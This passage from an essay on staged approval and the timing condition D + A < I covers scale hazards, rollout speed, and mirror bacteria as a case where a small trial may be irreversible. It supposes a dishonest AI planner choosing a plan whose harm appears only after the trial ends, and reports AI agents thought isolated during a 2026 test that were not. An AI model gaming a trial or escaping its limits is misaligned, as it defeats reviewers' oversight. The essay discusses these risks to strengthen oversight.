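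Other hazards depend on scale. A river may show no visible effect from the waste of 300 houses but be ruined by the waste of a million. In the earlier wheat example, a large deal might cause people to stock up on flour even if a small one went unnoticed. A trial of a strategy can also make the full plan more dangerous by showing a rival how it works.

A dishonest planner could exploit these limits by choosing a plan whose harm appears only after the trial ends. Reviewers can make this harder by keeping the trial's length secret or monitoring the early houses throughout the rollout. If they want stronger assurance about time or scale, they may need a bound that requires no trial, such as a limit on how much material the coating contains.

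### Whether there is time to respond

Staged approval works only if people can discover a problem and deal with it before the damage becomes permanent. Let D be the time until they detect it, A the time they need to act, and I the time until the harm is irreversible, all in a sequence that starts with the first exposure. The condition is

D + A < I

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule that an AI system must not change the world too quickly between reviews is much the same idea. Here the time to act, A, includes the time people spend arguing about what the evidence means and any delay between stopping the plan and ending the harm. With CFCs, decades passed before anyone recognised the danger, and the gases stayed in the air long after production fell.

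Suppose a laboratory needs four months to discover that the coating releases a poison, and the poison causes permanent injury after a year. In a trial of 300 houses, the organisers could then deliver bottled water within days, well before anyone was permanently injured. If the coating were already in a million houses, replacing the pipes or providing another supply might take a further 20 months, and people would be permanently injured in that time. A small first stage therefore reduces the time needed to respond as well as the number of people at risk.

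Leveson and Thomas warn that a check made after a hazard has occurred is likely to be too late to prevent a loss. They would start with earlier signs, such as a thinning coating. In the condition, an earlier sign reduces D, and a prepared response reduces A.

A fast planner can reduce I. Suppose a river suffers lasting damage once 100,000 houses have the coating. Builders who coat 2,000 houses a month reach that number after 50 months. If an AI system organises the work and they coat 20,000 a month, they reach it after five. If detection and response take 24 months in total, only the slower programme leaves enough time. To be safe, the builders would have to coat fewer than about 4,200 houses a month.

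AI systems might also speed up the response by analysing water samples or planning repairs. But some delays are hard to shorten. A disease may take five years to cause symptoms, and a government may need months to agree on a recall.

In an unfamiliar field, the reviewers won't know that 100,000 houses is the limit, so they can't calculate I in this way. They can still limit the speed of the rollout, keep the material where someone can retrieve it, and test the recall procedure in advance. They should also keep checking that the limits on the trial hold. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that people had assumed to be isolated during a test turned out not to be. If a trial's limits fail, a small first stage may expose far more people than the reviewers approved.

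### Mirror life and trials that may be impossible to undo

With mirror life, even the first step might violate the timing condition. Many of the molecules in living things have two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made yet, would use the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Two of them write in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. The group estimated that someone could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years, and feared that it might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies.

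If they are right, a release could be impossible to recall. Because the bacteria would reproduce, keeping the first release small would do little to limit the eventual damage. People might detect the problem quickly and still have no way to respond, which would make A effectively infinite. Watching a small trial and correcting mistakes would then not work.

According to KZ24's Russian-language news report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, RAND made a similar argument in July 2026. RAND said it may be too late to correct mistakes once the first viable organism exists, so it proposed a strategy to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life.

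The strict barriers and weakened organisms of the Asilomar model may not make work on mirror bacteria safe enough. A single escape might be enough to cause serious harm, and once the method was known, somebody could deliberately make or release a stronger version. Asilomar is also a precedent for caution here, because the scientists there deferred the experiments they considered too dangerous for the available containment.

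Others question how strong the evidence of danger is. The immunologist Perrin told AAI (2025), an association of immunologists, that the warning gave too little attention to the immune system's ability to respond and to existing drugs. Ruslan Medzhitov, who co-wrote the report, replied that everyone needs to agree on how to proceed because an accidental escape could be devastating for the entire world. These positions are compatible, because the danger could be uncertain and still too serious to test by releasing the organism.

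Since then, the debate has largely been about how early in the research to stop. A statement from the 2025 conference The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology said that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not introduced one immediately.

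Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist who makes mirror-image molecules, thinks creating a whole mirror organism is far beyond present science. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that he and others consider calls for a broad moratorium on early research premature. Mirror molecules that cannot reproduce may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* argues for rules that would still allow such molecules while limiting work aimed at a living mirror organism.

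That limit is hard to set because harmless steps can make the dangerous one easier. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. The board warned that further progress could reduce the cost and widen the range of people who might attempt it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders not to create mirror bacteria.

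The scientists could give this warning early because they knew enough biology to suspect the danger. Reviewers of an AI system's plan may not have that knowledge, but they can ask whether anything in the first stage could reproduce, spread or persist beyond their control. If it could, even a small trial may not be a safe way to find out what it does.
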